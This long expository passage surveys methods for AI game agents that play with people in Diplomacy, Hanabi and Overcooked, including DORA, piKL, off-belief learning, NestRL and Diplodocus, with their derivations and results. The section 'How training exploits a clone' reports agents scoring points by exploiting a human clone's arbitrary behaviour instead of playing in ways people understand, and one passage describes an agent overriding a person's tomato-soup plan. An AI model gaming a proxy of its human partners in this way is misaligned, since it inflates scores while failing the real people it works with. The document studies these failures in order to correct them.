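Diplomacy is a clearer example, because the same training method succeeded in a two-player version and failed in the full game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so a network proposes a small number of candidates for each player. DORA estimates the result of each combination one turn ahead and computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. It then trains the network to propose the orders that the equilibrium favours, and a second network to predict each position's value. To find good orders that the network does not propose, DORA changes the orders of neighbouring units in a good candidate and keeps the best variation if it improves the result.

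In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France versus Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Because this version is zero-sum and has only two players, a sound strategy does not depend on sharing habits with the opponent.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. An agent as strong as its opponents would score about 14.3%. DipNet is the imitation network that Paquette and colleagues trained on human games, and SearchBot adds search to a policy that also learned from human games.

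| One agent | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Similar training, started from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

Copies of DORA decisively beat a lone SearchBot, but a lone DORA did slightly worse than average against six SearchBots. DORA also beat the weaker DipNets, though by much less than SearchBot did. These opponents were all programs, so the table shows how DORA fares against human-like play rather than against people.

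The likely reason is that alliances in Diplomacy require exact agreement. If DORA supports a neighbour's attack on Burgundy and the neighbour attacks Munich instead, the support is wasted. Two DORAs from separate training runs had the same trouble with each other. One scored 7.5% at a table with six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% at a table with six copies of the first. The agent that started from human games did well among SearchBots and badly among DORAs, so an agent's starting point in training largely determined which partners it could work with.

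Bakhtin and colleagues also had DORA search during play, computing an equilibrium on every turn with rollouts two turns deep, but this didn't make it fit in with the human-like players. The search took the other players' candidate orders from DORA's own network, so it was looking for good replies to six copies of DORA. They started training their next agent from a model trained to imitate human players, and found that they no longer needed the step that looks for overlooked orders.

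### How training exploits a clone

Starting from human data also causes a problem if an agent trains for long against a clone. As with the unexpected word "green" in the two-word game, the clone's answers in situations that no recorded player faced are accidents of training, and some of them earn points.

Suppose the agent in the two-word game is now the hinter, and its partner is a clone of the club's guessers. The clone plays left after "red" 80% of the time and right after "blue" 80% of the time, so an agent that uses these words in the usual way wins 80% of rounds. The agent can also choose from ten other words that nobody at the club has ever said. For each of these, the clone plays left with an arbitrary probability from 0 to 1.

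If those ten probabilities are independent and evenly spread, the largest will average 10/11, or about 91%, and the smallest 1/11, or about 9%. The agent can then win about 91% of its rounds with the clone by saying the word with the largest probability when the left card wins and the word with the smallest when the right card wins. With a hundred new words, it would win about 99%. A person who hears a random word doesn't know what it means and wins 50% of rounds, much less than with plain "red" and "blue".

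Reinforcement learning finds such words by trying many actions and making those that happen to earn more points more likely. The training score rises as the agent moves away from human play, so it can't be used to detect the problem. Hanabi allows few actions per turn, but a clone with a memory reacts to the whole history of a game, so an agent can try a vast number of odd sequences.

The Overcooked clones sometimes stood still or kept walking into things, so Carroll and colleagues programmed them to act at random after three steps in the same place. An agent could learn to clear a blocked passage by waiting for the random move. A person might take that pause as an invitation to go first, or as a sign that the agent was broken, and either reading would lead to actions the clone never took.

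Carroll and colleagues warned that agents trained with reinforcement learning would exploit clones of human players in unfamiliar situations. They proposed collecting new games between people and the current agent, retraining the clone on them and repeating the process. This would correct the clone in the situations the agent leads it into, but every round needs more human players.

### The case for better training

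Researchers who work on training can argue that sufficiently broad training makes search during play unnecessary. If an agent has practised with enough kinds of partner in enough situations, very little that a person does will be unfamiliar. A network with a memory can also infer what sort of partner it has from the partner's moves. It needs no explicit model of people, the part that failed in Carroll and colleagues' planner. It also chooses a move almost at once, which matters in a cooking video game, where an agent cannot wait a minute for a search to finish.

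Off-belief learning, from 2021, tries to avoid arbitrary conventions. During training, the agent interprets earlier moves as if a fixed policy had made them, and assumes that everyone will play well from then on. At the first level, the fixed policy is random. In the two-word game, a random hinter says "red" half the time whichever card wins, so Bayes' rule gives each card a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, chance of being the winner, and the word carries no information. In Hanabi, the rules require hints to be true, so even a random partner who points out a red card reveals that it is red. The agent therefore learns to use hints for their literal content.

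At the second level, the agent assumes that its partner plays like the first-level agent. Such a partner gives a hint when the literal information is useful, so the second-level agent can infer that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Each further level likewise assumes a partner from the level below. Separate training runs tend to arrive at the same conventions because each level has a fixed starting point rather than one set by chance.

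*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) measured how well these agents play with other programs. First-level agents averaged 21.27 points with copies of themselves and 21.17 with agents from other training runs. Fourth-level agents averaged 24.17 and 23.93, but only 13.54 with a mixed pool of unrelated Hanabi programs, less than the 16.40 averaged by other-play agents.

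Siu and colleagues then had 241 people play with eight agents, including three levels of off-belief learning, other-play and SmartBot. The team's score again poorly predicted which agents people preferred. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, such as discarding a known playable card. This is one argument for better training, since researchers could measure these qualities without people and reward them.

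Siu and colleagues included SPARTA only in games between programs. They describe their version of other-play as having a "search-based heuristic", but the addition they define is an extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, not simulation during play. They left out agents that imitate people because the models were not publicly available.

### Practising with a population

Fictitious co-play takes the opposite approach to off-belief learning by exposing the agent to many conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in two stages. Researchers first train several self-play agents from different random seeds and save copies from early, middle and late in training. They then freeze these copies and train a new agent with all of them. The different seeds produce different habits,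 and the early copies play like beginners. The new agent can't develop a private code with the copies because they no longer learn.

The training partners are still all trained to get the highest score, but people sometimes want something else. An *Overcooked* player may prefer tomatoes to onions, for example. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a fictitious co-play agent that ignored a person's attempts to make tomato soup and made the soup worthless by adding onions.

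Later methods chose training partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, which trains a population of agents with different conventions, and tested it with 25 people in an Overcooked kitchen where the cooks must agree on which way to walk round. The CoMeDi agent was the only one tested that did better with people than an expert human partner did, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). People followed several conventions, and the researchers credit CoMeDi's success to discovering more than one of them and coping better when people departed from them.

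Zhang and colleagues also varied the kitchens. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains six self-play agents across thousands of randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late copies of each. A new agent then trains with all these partners, again in changing kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that an agent able to work in any kitchen might have to learn more general ways to cooperate.

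The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen from the game so far and its own next action. To do this well, it must anticipate what its partner will do. Agents from separate runs worked together less well without this prediction task. Agents trained with the task held information about their partner's skill in the network's memory and acted on it. In one position, the agent put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, predicting that the partner would finish that soup. With a less trained partner, it went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

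Seventy-three people tested the method in two of Carroll and colleagues' original kitchens. Each person played one game with each of six agents, in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its five competitors had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

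This is strong evidence that training can prevent many of the failures seen in 2019. But every competitor was another trained network that did not search and had not trained with a model of human play, so the experiment compares ways of training and does not show whether search would improve the results. Each person also played only 200 time steps with each agent, too few to develop many shared habits.

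The kitchens also matter, because both cooks can see everything in them and one of the two kitchens is Counter Circuit, where unfamiliar states cause much of the usual failure. In a harder case that Zhang and colleagues simulated, two agents had to meet at either of two goals, an arbitrary choice like those in the lever game. Agents that had practised only with themselves, though in many environments, coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

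### Partners who adapt in return

People change their play in response to an agent, whereas a frozen partner changes only in ways it learned during training. If two cooks try to follow each other, they may keep swapping plans and never finish a dish. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) studied this in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each cook, and the cooks cannot talk, so they must settle on a recipe through their actions. They play five short episodes in a row, which gives them time to adapt.

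NestRL trains its agents in layers. The bottom layer consists of hand-written cooks with fixed habits. The next agents train with these cooks, so they learn to wait and see which recipe their partner has chosen. They committed later than their partner in 85.5% of episodes. The researchers then freeze these followers and train the final agent with them. Because its partners wait, this agent learns to lead, and it committed first in 79.6% of episodes.

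Biswas and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training never creates private signals. The proof relies on the bottom layer containing none and on each later agent training only with frozen partners. It also assumes that each agent learns to play perfectly with every partner in the layer below, which real training may not achieve. By their definition, a signal is private only if it works with no other convention, so an agent that succeeds with ordinary partners cannot be using one. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that people will understand the agent.

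In the experiments, agents that learned simultaneously succeeded in every episode with their training partners, but in only 18.75% with partners from other runs. Some failed together even when they had chosen the same recipe. Agents trained in layers lost 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with new partners. But these partners came from the same kind of training as the old ones, which makes the test easier than meeting a stranger.

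Twenty-five people then played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, a trained agent that tries to identify its partner's strategy from the partner's behaviour. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People also rated NestRL more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it.

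PACE had trained only with partners that do not adapt. When Biswas and colleagues gave PACE's network the layered training, its success with adaptive partners in simulation rose from 56% to 83%, about the same as NestRL's 82%. The improvement seems to come much more from the choice of training partners than from the network's design, but nobody tested the retrained PACE with people. Neither agent searched during the games with people, so it is unknown whether a few simulated episodes would have helped PACE pick a recipe and stick to it.

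## Search kept close to human play, 2021 to 2022

A clone of human players copies their blunders along with their habits. Search removes many of the blunders, but it may replace them with moves that no person would make or understand. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, by Jacob, Wu and colleagues at Meta, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University, introduced piKL, a method meant to avoid both problems. It searches during play but penalises departures from an anchor policy, a clone trained on human games.

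### The penalty and its solution

Let τ(a) be the anchor's probability for action a, Q(a) the average result of that action in simulation, and π the policy that the search has to choose. piKL chooses the π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

The first term is the expected value of playing π. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far π is from the anchor:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)],

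with natural logarithms here and below. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more weight on actions that are unlikely under the anchor. The regularisation strength λ sets the price of leaving the anchor. At λ = 0 the agent takes the action with the highest value, and at a very high λ it copies the clone.

The solution takes only a few lines of algebra. Define

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

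where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(a) = λ log[π*(a)/τ(a)] + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the anchor, and what remains is

λ log Z − λ D(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π*. Under π*, each action's probability is proportional to its anchor probability times exp(Q/λ).

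Suppose a Hanabi agent can give a hint, discard a card or play a card it hasn't identified. In simulation these lead to 18.0, 19.0 and 19.5 points, but the clone nearly always hints.

| λ | Hint | Discard | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| 1 | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A greedy version of piKL takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. The action with the highest τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) is also the one with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), so search overrules action a in favour of b only when

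Q(b) − Q(a) > λ log[τ(a) / τ(b)].

With λ = 0.5, discarding must beat the hint by 0.5 × log(80/19), or 0.72 points, and it does so with a margin of 1 point. Playing the unidentified card must beat the hint by 2.19 points but does so by only 1.5, so the agent discards. SPARTA uses the same threshold of 0.05 points for every action, so it would have played the card. Under piKL, each tenfold drop in an action's anchor probability adds 2.3λ to the gain it needs, and the agent never chooses an action that the clone rules out.

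This rule can stop an agent from exploiting arbitrary behaviour in a clone, such as its reply to a word nobody at the club uses. In the two-word game, suppose "red" wins 80% of rounds with the clone and "green" wins 91%. If the anchor's probabilities for the two words are 80% and 0.01%, the agent will prefer "green" only if it raises the win rate by more than about 9λ. The actual gain is 0.11, so any λ above about 0.012 keeps the agent on "red".

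The penalty does not help the greedy agent play with the club member who reverses the usual convention. The anchor and the simulated partner both come from the same recorded games, and both favour "red". The agent therefore still loses every round with that member.

### Why tree search already has an anchor

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues did not need a new algorithm. The usual method there is Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates one line of play at a time and builds a tree of the positions it has reached. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest

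Q(a) + c τ(a) √N / (1 + n(a)),

where n(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that begins in proportion to a network's probability for the move, called the prior, and shrinks as the search tries the move more often. When the simulations are finished, the program chooses moves in proportion to how often it tried them.

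Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* that these proportions approximately solve a penalised problem much like piKL's. Let y(a) be the share of the search that goes to move a, counting one extra try for every legal move to avoid dividing by zero. The quantity that the search maximises is then

Q(a) + λ τ(a) / y(a), with λ = c √N / (|A| + N),

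where |A| is the number of legal moves. This is also the rate at which the objective Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ D(τ ‖ y) increases with y(a). Each simulation therefore goes to the move that would improve the objective fastest. At the optimum the rate is the same number α for every move, because otherwise moving some of the search from one move to another would help. Solving for the share gives

y(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)).

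The tree-search formula reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence, so its solution differs from piKL's exponential one. For two moves with equal anchor probabilities, values of 1 and 0, and λ = 0.25, the exponential formula gives the worse move a probability of 2%, while the tree-search formula gives it 11%. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered much less than having some reasonable penalty.

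In Grill and colleagues' formula, longer searches also weaken the penalty. Once the number of simulations, N, is much larger than the number of legal moves, λ is roughly c/√N, so quadrupling N halves it. A program that starts from a human prior and searches for a long time will drift away from human play unless its designers also increase c.

### Predicting moves in chess and Go

The anchors in chess were three Maia networks. Other researchers had trained each of these clones on about 10 million online games to imitate players in one rating band. For Go, Jacob and colleagues trained their own clone on roughly 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from the next two years. They then ran tree search from each clone with only 50 simulations per move and counted how often the program's first choice matched the human player's move.

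| Players | Clone alone | Search, best c | Search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% (c = 5) | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% (c = 5) | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% (c = 2) | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% (c = 2) | 57.1% |

The improvements are small, though most are several times the standard error of about 0.1 points. Playing strength improved far more. With c = 2, a setting that also made the program more like the people it was predicting, search won 88.0% of its chess games against the strongest Maia network and 87.6% of its Go games against the Go clone.

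Earlier researchers found that adding search made Maia's predictions worse, but they used the settings of an ordinary chess engine. The last column of the table shows a similar loss when the penalty is too weak. Strong programs that learned without human games predict human moves even less accurately. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program, which matched only 35% to 43% of professional moves.

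Search probably helped because people plan ahead, which a clone choosing its move in one step imitates poorly. It helped more with stronger players and in slower games. For players rated 1900–1999, it added 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 in the slowest games, where players had 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. The second figure has a standard error of about 0.6, but the trend also appears among players rated 1500–1599.

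Search also improved the probabilities the program gave to all the moves. Jacob and colleagues could not measure this from the raw counts, because 50 simulations may leave a move untried, and a move given zero probability counts as an infinite error if a person then makes it. They instead used the smooth solution to the penalised problem, which gives every move in the anchor some probability.

No humans played against these programs in the study. Maia's strongest network appears to play below the level of the people it imitates, except in very fast games. Jacob and colleagues expected a well-tuned search to come closer to that level, based on its wins against the clone.

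Later chess programs combine human models and search in other ways. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which predicts how long a person would think about a move and runs a number of simulations proportional to that time. By Grill and colleagues' formula, with c fixed, this also loosens the anchor in the positions where people think longest. *Matilda* (2026) instead learns to re-rank a human model's moves using the results of an engine's search.

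### Players who move at the same time

Tree search doesn't suit Diplomacy, where the value of an order depends on what six other players are ordering at the same time. The version of piKL for such games builds on an older algorithm, hedge, which simulates the same turn many times. After each simulation, hedge calculates what each player's possible actions would have earned against the other players' latest choices, and adds the result to a running total for each action. Actions with higher totals become more likely in the next simulation.

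piKL-hedge adds the anchor to this calculation. After t rounds, let Q̄(a) be the average value of action a so far, and let η be a learning rate that controls how quickly the policy reacts. The next policy is

π(a) ∝ exp{[tη Q̄(a) + tηλ log τ(a)] / (1 + tηλ)},

where ∝ means "proportional to". In the first rounds the 1 in the denominator keeps the policy close to uniform. As the rounds go on it becomes negligible, and the formula approaches τ(a) exp(Q̄(a)/λ), the solution derived above with an average value in place of Q. The algorithm's final answer is each player's average policy over all the rounds.

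A strong enough penalty for departing from the anchor can rule out a convention that most people don't use. In one example, two allies each attack either Burgundy or Munich, and each gains 1 if they pick the same target and nothing if they don't. In recorded games, people pick Burgundy 80% of the time. Without a penalty, two allies who always attack Munich have no more reason to change than two who always attack Burgundy. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, only one pair of policies is stable, meaning that neither ally has reason to change. Both allies then attack Burgundy about 96% of the time. When the penalty is weakened to λ = 0.1, a second stable pair appears in which both almost always attack Munich.

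Jacob and colleagues prove two theorems about the method. The first holds for any number of players and says how far the average policy can end up from the anchor:

D(average policy ‖ τ) ≤ (R/T + D_max) / λ.

T is the number of rounds, and D_max is an upper bound on the possible rewards. R is the regret, which is how much more the player would have earned, after penalties, by using the best single policy in every round. With a suitable learning rate, R/T shrinks towards zero, so the distance is eventually at most D_max/λ. This limit is loose at realistic settings. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, which even a policy that always chose an action with an anchor probability of 0.005% would satisfy.

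The second theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the average policies approach an approximate equilibrium of the original game, without penalties, where neither player can gain more than λβ by changing policy. Here β is the natural logarithm of one divided by the smallest anchor probability, and the bound uses the larger of the two players' values of λβ. If the least likely action has a probability of 0.1%, then β is 6.9, and at λ = 0.01 neither player can gain more than 0.07. Raising λ weakens this guarantee but strengthens the one from the first theorem. Only the first theorem applies to seven-player Diplomacy, so the case for using piKL there depends on how well it plays.

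### Score and accuracy in Diplomacy

On each turn of no-press Diplomacy, the agent carries out these steps:

1. A clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program runs 512 rounds of piKL-hedge on those candidates. A second network, which also learned from human games, estimates how well each player stands after the orders take effect.
3. The agent chooses its orders from its own average policy.

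The penalty for departing from the clone applies to every simulated player, so it affects the agent's predictions of the others as well as its own orders. DORA's search had no such penalty to keep it close to human play.

Jacob and colleagues first tested one piKL agent against six clones, then one clone against six piKL agents. If the two were equally strong, the lone player would score 14.3% in either case.

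| λ | One piKL agent, six clones | One clone, six piKL agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| 0 (plain hedge) | 46.5% | 1.5% |

They also had the agents predict the orders in 226 human games. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as well as the clone did and was clearly stronger. With a milder penalty, λ = 0.001, it was somewhat less accurate but scored much higher. It still predicted human orders about 6 percentage points better than search without a penalty, and it scored about 6 points more than plain hedge against the clones.

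The score probably rises because success in Diplomacy depends heavily on other players' cooperation. An agent that predicts its neighbours better wastes less support, and it may receive more if its own orders look familiar to them. The experiments don't separate these effects, because the penalty applied to every simulated player at once.

The advantage was smaller when Jacob and colleagues filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. In those games, piKL with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and a similar search without a penalty averaged 31.3%. The standard errors were 0.7 points each, so the difference could be due to chance. The clone averaged 7.9%. One piKL agent playing against six SearchBots scored 16.6%, or 20.3% when it used SearchBot's more compute-intensive search settings. Both scores were higher than a lone DORA's.

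DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders for individual units. An agent with similar training that started from human games predicted only 37.8%, although agents of that kind had scored well among SearchBots in Bakhtin and colleagues' tests. Evidently, an agent can score well among human-like programs without being good at predicting human moves.

### A human anchor for SPARTA

In an appendix on Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues added the same penalty to SPARTA, using a clone of human players as both the blueprint and the anchor. They replaced SPARTA's exact belief, which an unexpected human move can leave empty, with a network trained on games the clone played with itself.

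For each decision, the agent divides 10,000 rollouts equally among the legal actions and has the clone play both seats to the end of the game. The average final score for each action a is Q(a), which the agent then weighs against the clone's probability for that action, as described above.

The first column of results below shows how often the agent's preferred move matched the human's in 4,000 games that the clone had not trained on. The other columns show average scores over 4,000 games between programs that always took their preferred move. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

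| λ | Human moves predicted | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 21.91 | 22.36 |
| 10 | 63.7% | 21.45 | 21.98 |
| Clone alone | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

These values of λ look much larger than those in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores run up to 25. If the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a λ of 0.5 would become 0.02.

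Search without a penalty raised the clone's score by about three points but matched only 25.3% of human moves, compared with 63.6% for the clone. This is probably because several moves in Hanabi often have almost the same value in simulation. Search without a penalty picks the highest-valued move even if it leads by a fraction of a point, while people pick the customary one. At λ = 0.5, a move one-tenth as likely as the clone's most likely move is preferred to it only if its simulated value is at least 1.15 points higher. This penalty raised the share of human moves matched to 56.0%.

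At λ = 10 the agent predicted people as well as the clone did, with a difference of 0.05 points that is well within the margin of error. It still scored 1.73 points more than the clone when one player searched. At that setting, even a move half as likely as the clone's favourite must gain 6.9 points to be chosen. Few positions offer that much, except those where the favourite move risks the team's last life and with it the whole score. Jacob and colleagues read through the games and saw the agent avoid such losses while otherwise keeping the clone's strategies and human-like signals.

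Search helped even more when programs sampled their moves from their policies. The clone averaged only 8.81 points this way, because it occasionally drew a terrible move. With λ = 10, the average rose to 11.04 when one player searched and to 15.23 when two did.

All of these scores come from self-play, with no human players. When one player searches, the partner is the same clone that the search simulates, so the searching player's model of its partner is exactly right. The accuracy test uses human moves, but only one position at a time. The recorded game continues with the person's actual move whatever the agent predicted, so the test doesn't measure how a person would have responded to the agent's own hints.

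The approach has nonetheless spread within Hanabi research. In 2022, Hu and colleagues applied piKL to a trained best response. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built its human proxies by training clones further with a penalty that kept them close to human play.

### Search that leaves its own training data

With one searching player, Jacob and colleagues measured 23.07 points at λ = 0.5 and 22.78 without a penalty, a difference about seven times its standard error. If the simulated values were accurate, a penalty should generally lower the score, since it sometimes prevents the agent from taking the best move. When they gave the search without a penalty exact beliefs instead of the network, it scored 23.49.

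They suggest that the search took the game outside the belief network's training data. The network was trained on games in which both players followed the clone. Suppose the search finds an unusual hint that looks slightly better than the clone's choice. The partner's reply now follows a hint that was rare in the training games, so on the next turn the network estimates the agent's hand less accurately. The next search starts its rollouts from that estimate and may choose an even more unusual move. All the unfamiliarity in this example comes from the agent's own moves.

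A mild penalty makes these departures rarer, which keeps the game closer to those the network was trained on. Exact beliefs don't have this problem, because the program recalculates them from the cards and the clone's policy, however unusual the game has become. Hu and colleagues had suspected a similar problem with long rollouts in Learned Belief Search.

Jacob and colleagues present this only as a possible reason, and they don't report how accurate the belief network was at each value of λ. The score was better with exact beliefs, which shows that errors in the network lowered the score, but those errors may not have been concentrated in unfamiliar games, since the network also makes some mistakes in ordinary ones. A penalty would help in either case if the errors made unusual moves look better than they were. Measuring the network's accuracy in games played at different values of λ would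 help separate the two explanations.

With a human partner, exact beliefs computed from the clone could be wrong too, because a person would probably respond to a strange hint differently from the clone.

### When both players search

When both players search, each wrongly assumes that the other follows the clone. Without a penalty, this error lowered the average score from 22.78 with one searcher to 19.98 with two, hardly more than the clone scored without search. But with λ = 0.5, the second searcher raised the average from 23.07 to 23.72. That is higher than one searcher achieved with exact beliefs, and it took roughly the same amount of computing because working out exact beliefs takes about half of SPARTA's time.

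Jacob and colleagues conclude that the penalty kept both players close enough to the clone that their false assumption did little harm, but still let them correct blunders. Lerer and colleagues' thresholds had a similar effect when two copies of SmartBot searched independently. Neither method has a proof that covers this case, so the two-player results are purely empirical.

Misjudging a searching copy is also a fairly small error, because the copy starts from the same clone, has the same penalty for departing from it, and departs only when simulation predicts more points. People depart from the clone's choices for other reasons, such as habit, inexperience or another convention. Penalising the agent's moves does not bring such a partner closer to the clone. The penalty also uses the same λ whether the partner is a beginner or an expert. Bakhtin and colleagues later replaced that single value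 with a distribution over many.

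## Planning with many kinds of human player in Diplomacy, 2022

Using a single value of λ means treating all players as equally willing to give up a customary move for a better one. Players differ in this, and the best single value for one position can be badly wrong in another.

Suppose a player chooses between customary orders, to which the clone gives 90%, and better orders, to which it gives 10%. Half of all players behave like piKL with λ = 0.1 and the other half like piKL with λ = 0.01. If the better orders raise the expected score by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, about 16% of the first group and 94% of the second choose them, or 55% overall. piKL with a single λ of 0.021 predicts the same 55%. In a more dangerous position, where the customary orders lower the expected score by 0.2, the mixed population still plays them 27% of the time, but the single-λ model predicts only 0.06%. An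 agent using that prediction would expect its neighbour to avoid the customary orders, and would be wrong in more than a quarter of such positions.

Bakhtin and colleagues therefore replaced the single λ with a probability distribution, in a method called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). Each value of λ stands for a type of player, from people who play much like the clone (high λ) to people who look harder for the best move (low λ).

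All these types share one anchor policy, so they differ only in how far they depart from the same common habits. A player who follows a rare convention doesn't match any of them. The method also uses the same distribution every turn, so it doesn't adjust when a particular neighbour plays carelessly. The clone can adapt a little, because its inputs include recent orders.

### One turn of planning

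Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL in an agent for no-press Diplomacy called Diplodocus. On each turn it does the following:

1. A network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players.
2. Each simulated player draws a λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and then draws orders from the piKL policy for that λ.
3. The program updates the policies as in piKL-hedge, using a value network to judge the resulting positions, and repeats steps 2 and 3 many times.
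4. Diplodocus chooses its real orders from its own policy at λ = 0.0001.

At that setting, a tenfold drop in an order's anchor probability adds only 0.00023 to the gain the order needs, so Diplodocus plays almost purely for points. In step 2, however, Diplodocus draws its own λ from the full range, as the other players do, because they don't know its type and their simulated replies should allow for every type it might be.

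The first turn uses higher values, from 0.01 to about 0.32, and Diplodocus plays at 0.01. This makes its openings varied in a way that is closer to human play.

Separating the agent's λ from everyone else's allows the same planner to produce quite different policies. In the previous section's example, two allies must attack the same target, and people choose Burgundy 80% of the time and Munich otherwise. With extreme settings, an agent paired with such a person would do as follows:

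| λ of simulated players | Agent's own λ | Agent's policy | Chance of matching the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation: Burgundy 80% of the time | 68% |
| Very high | Near zero | Best response to the clone: always Burgundy | 80% |
| Near zero | Near zero | An equilibrium: always Burgundy or always Munich | 80% or 20% |

Ordinary piKL uses the same λ for every player, so it can move between imitation and equilibrium but cannot reach the best response. Diplodocus uses a low λ for itself and a mixture of λ values for the other players, which puts it between a best response and an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues preferred this to a pure best response because the clone blunders more often than people do. An agent that plans around those blunders will set traps that people avoid, and may learn to exploit quirks that only the clone has.

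### The same planner in training

Diplodocus also ran this planner on every turn of its self-play training, in a procedure called RL-DiL-piKL. The policies it computed became training examples for the network that proposes orders. The value network learned to predict

V(s) = Σ σ(a) V(s after a),

where s is the current position, a is a combination of all players' orders, and σ(a) is the planner's probability for that combination. Both networks started from a clone trained on about 46,000 online games. They changed during training, but the anchor policy and the distribution of λ stayed fixed, so the planner kept pulling play back towards human habits.

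In each training game, players used randomly chosen values of λ. The proposal network therefore learned both ordinary human orders and stronger ones, and both networks trained on positions that arise from either kind of play. As a result, training covered some positions that would otherwise have been unfamiliar when the agent played people.

Training also improved the value estimates. Some defensive formations in Diplomacy hold indefinitely if their owner makes no mistakes. A value network that estimates outcomes as if everyone will keep playing like the clone underrates these formations, because the clone eventually makes a mistake. Self-play with planning has fewer blunders, so the network learns a better estimate.

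Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus, each with two types. Diplodocus-Low used λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. They also proved that, in two-player zero-sum games, DiL-piKL's policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with penalties included. As with piKL, this guarantee does not extend to seven players.

### Two hundred games with people

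The researchers organised a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The organisers paid them by the hour rather than by results to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, a best response to the clone.

Seven equal players would average 14.3% each. The ranks below compare the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings, which also account for the strength of the opposition and the country each participant played.

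| Participant | Games | Average score ± standard error | Elo | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages, but one played only two games and the other only one. For about the first 80 games, a contractor ended play early more often than the rules specified.

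Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of nearly 6 points. If the true gap were 4 points, each agent would need to play roughly 400 games for the difference to reach two standard errors. The tournament gives much stronger evidence that Diplodocus is better than DORA, which supports using human data but doesn't show that a distribution of λ is better than a simple best response.

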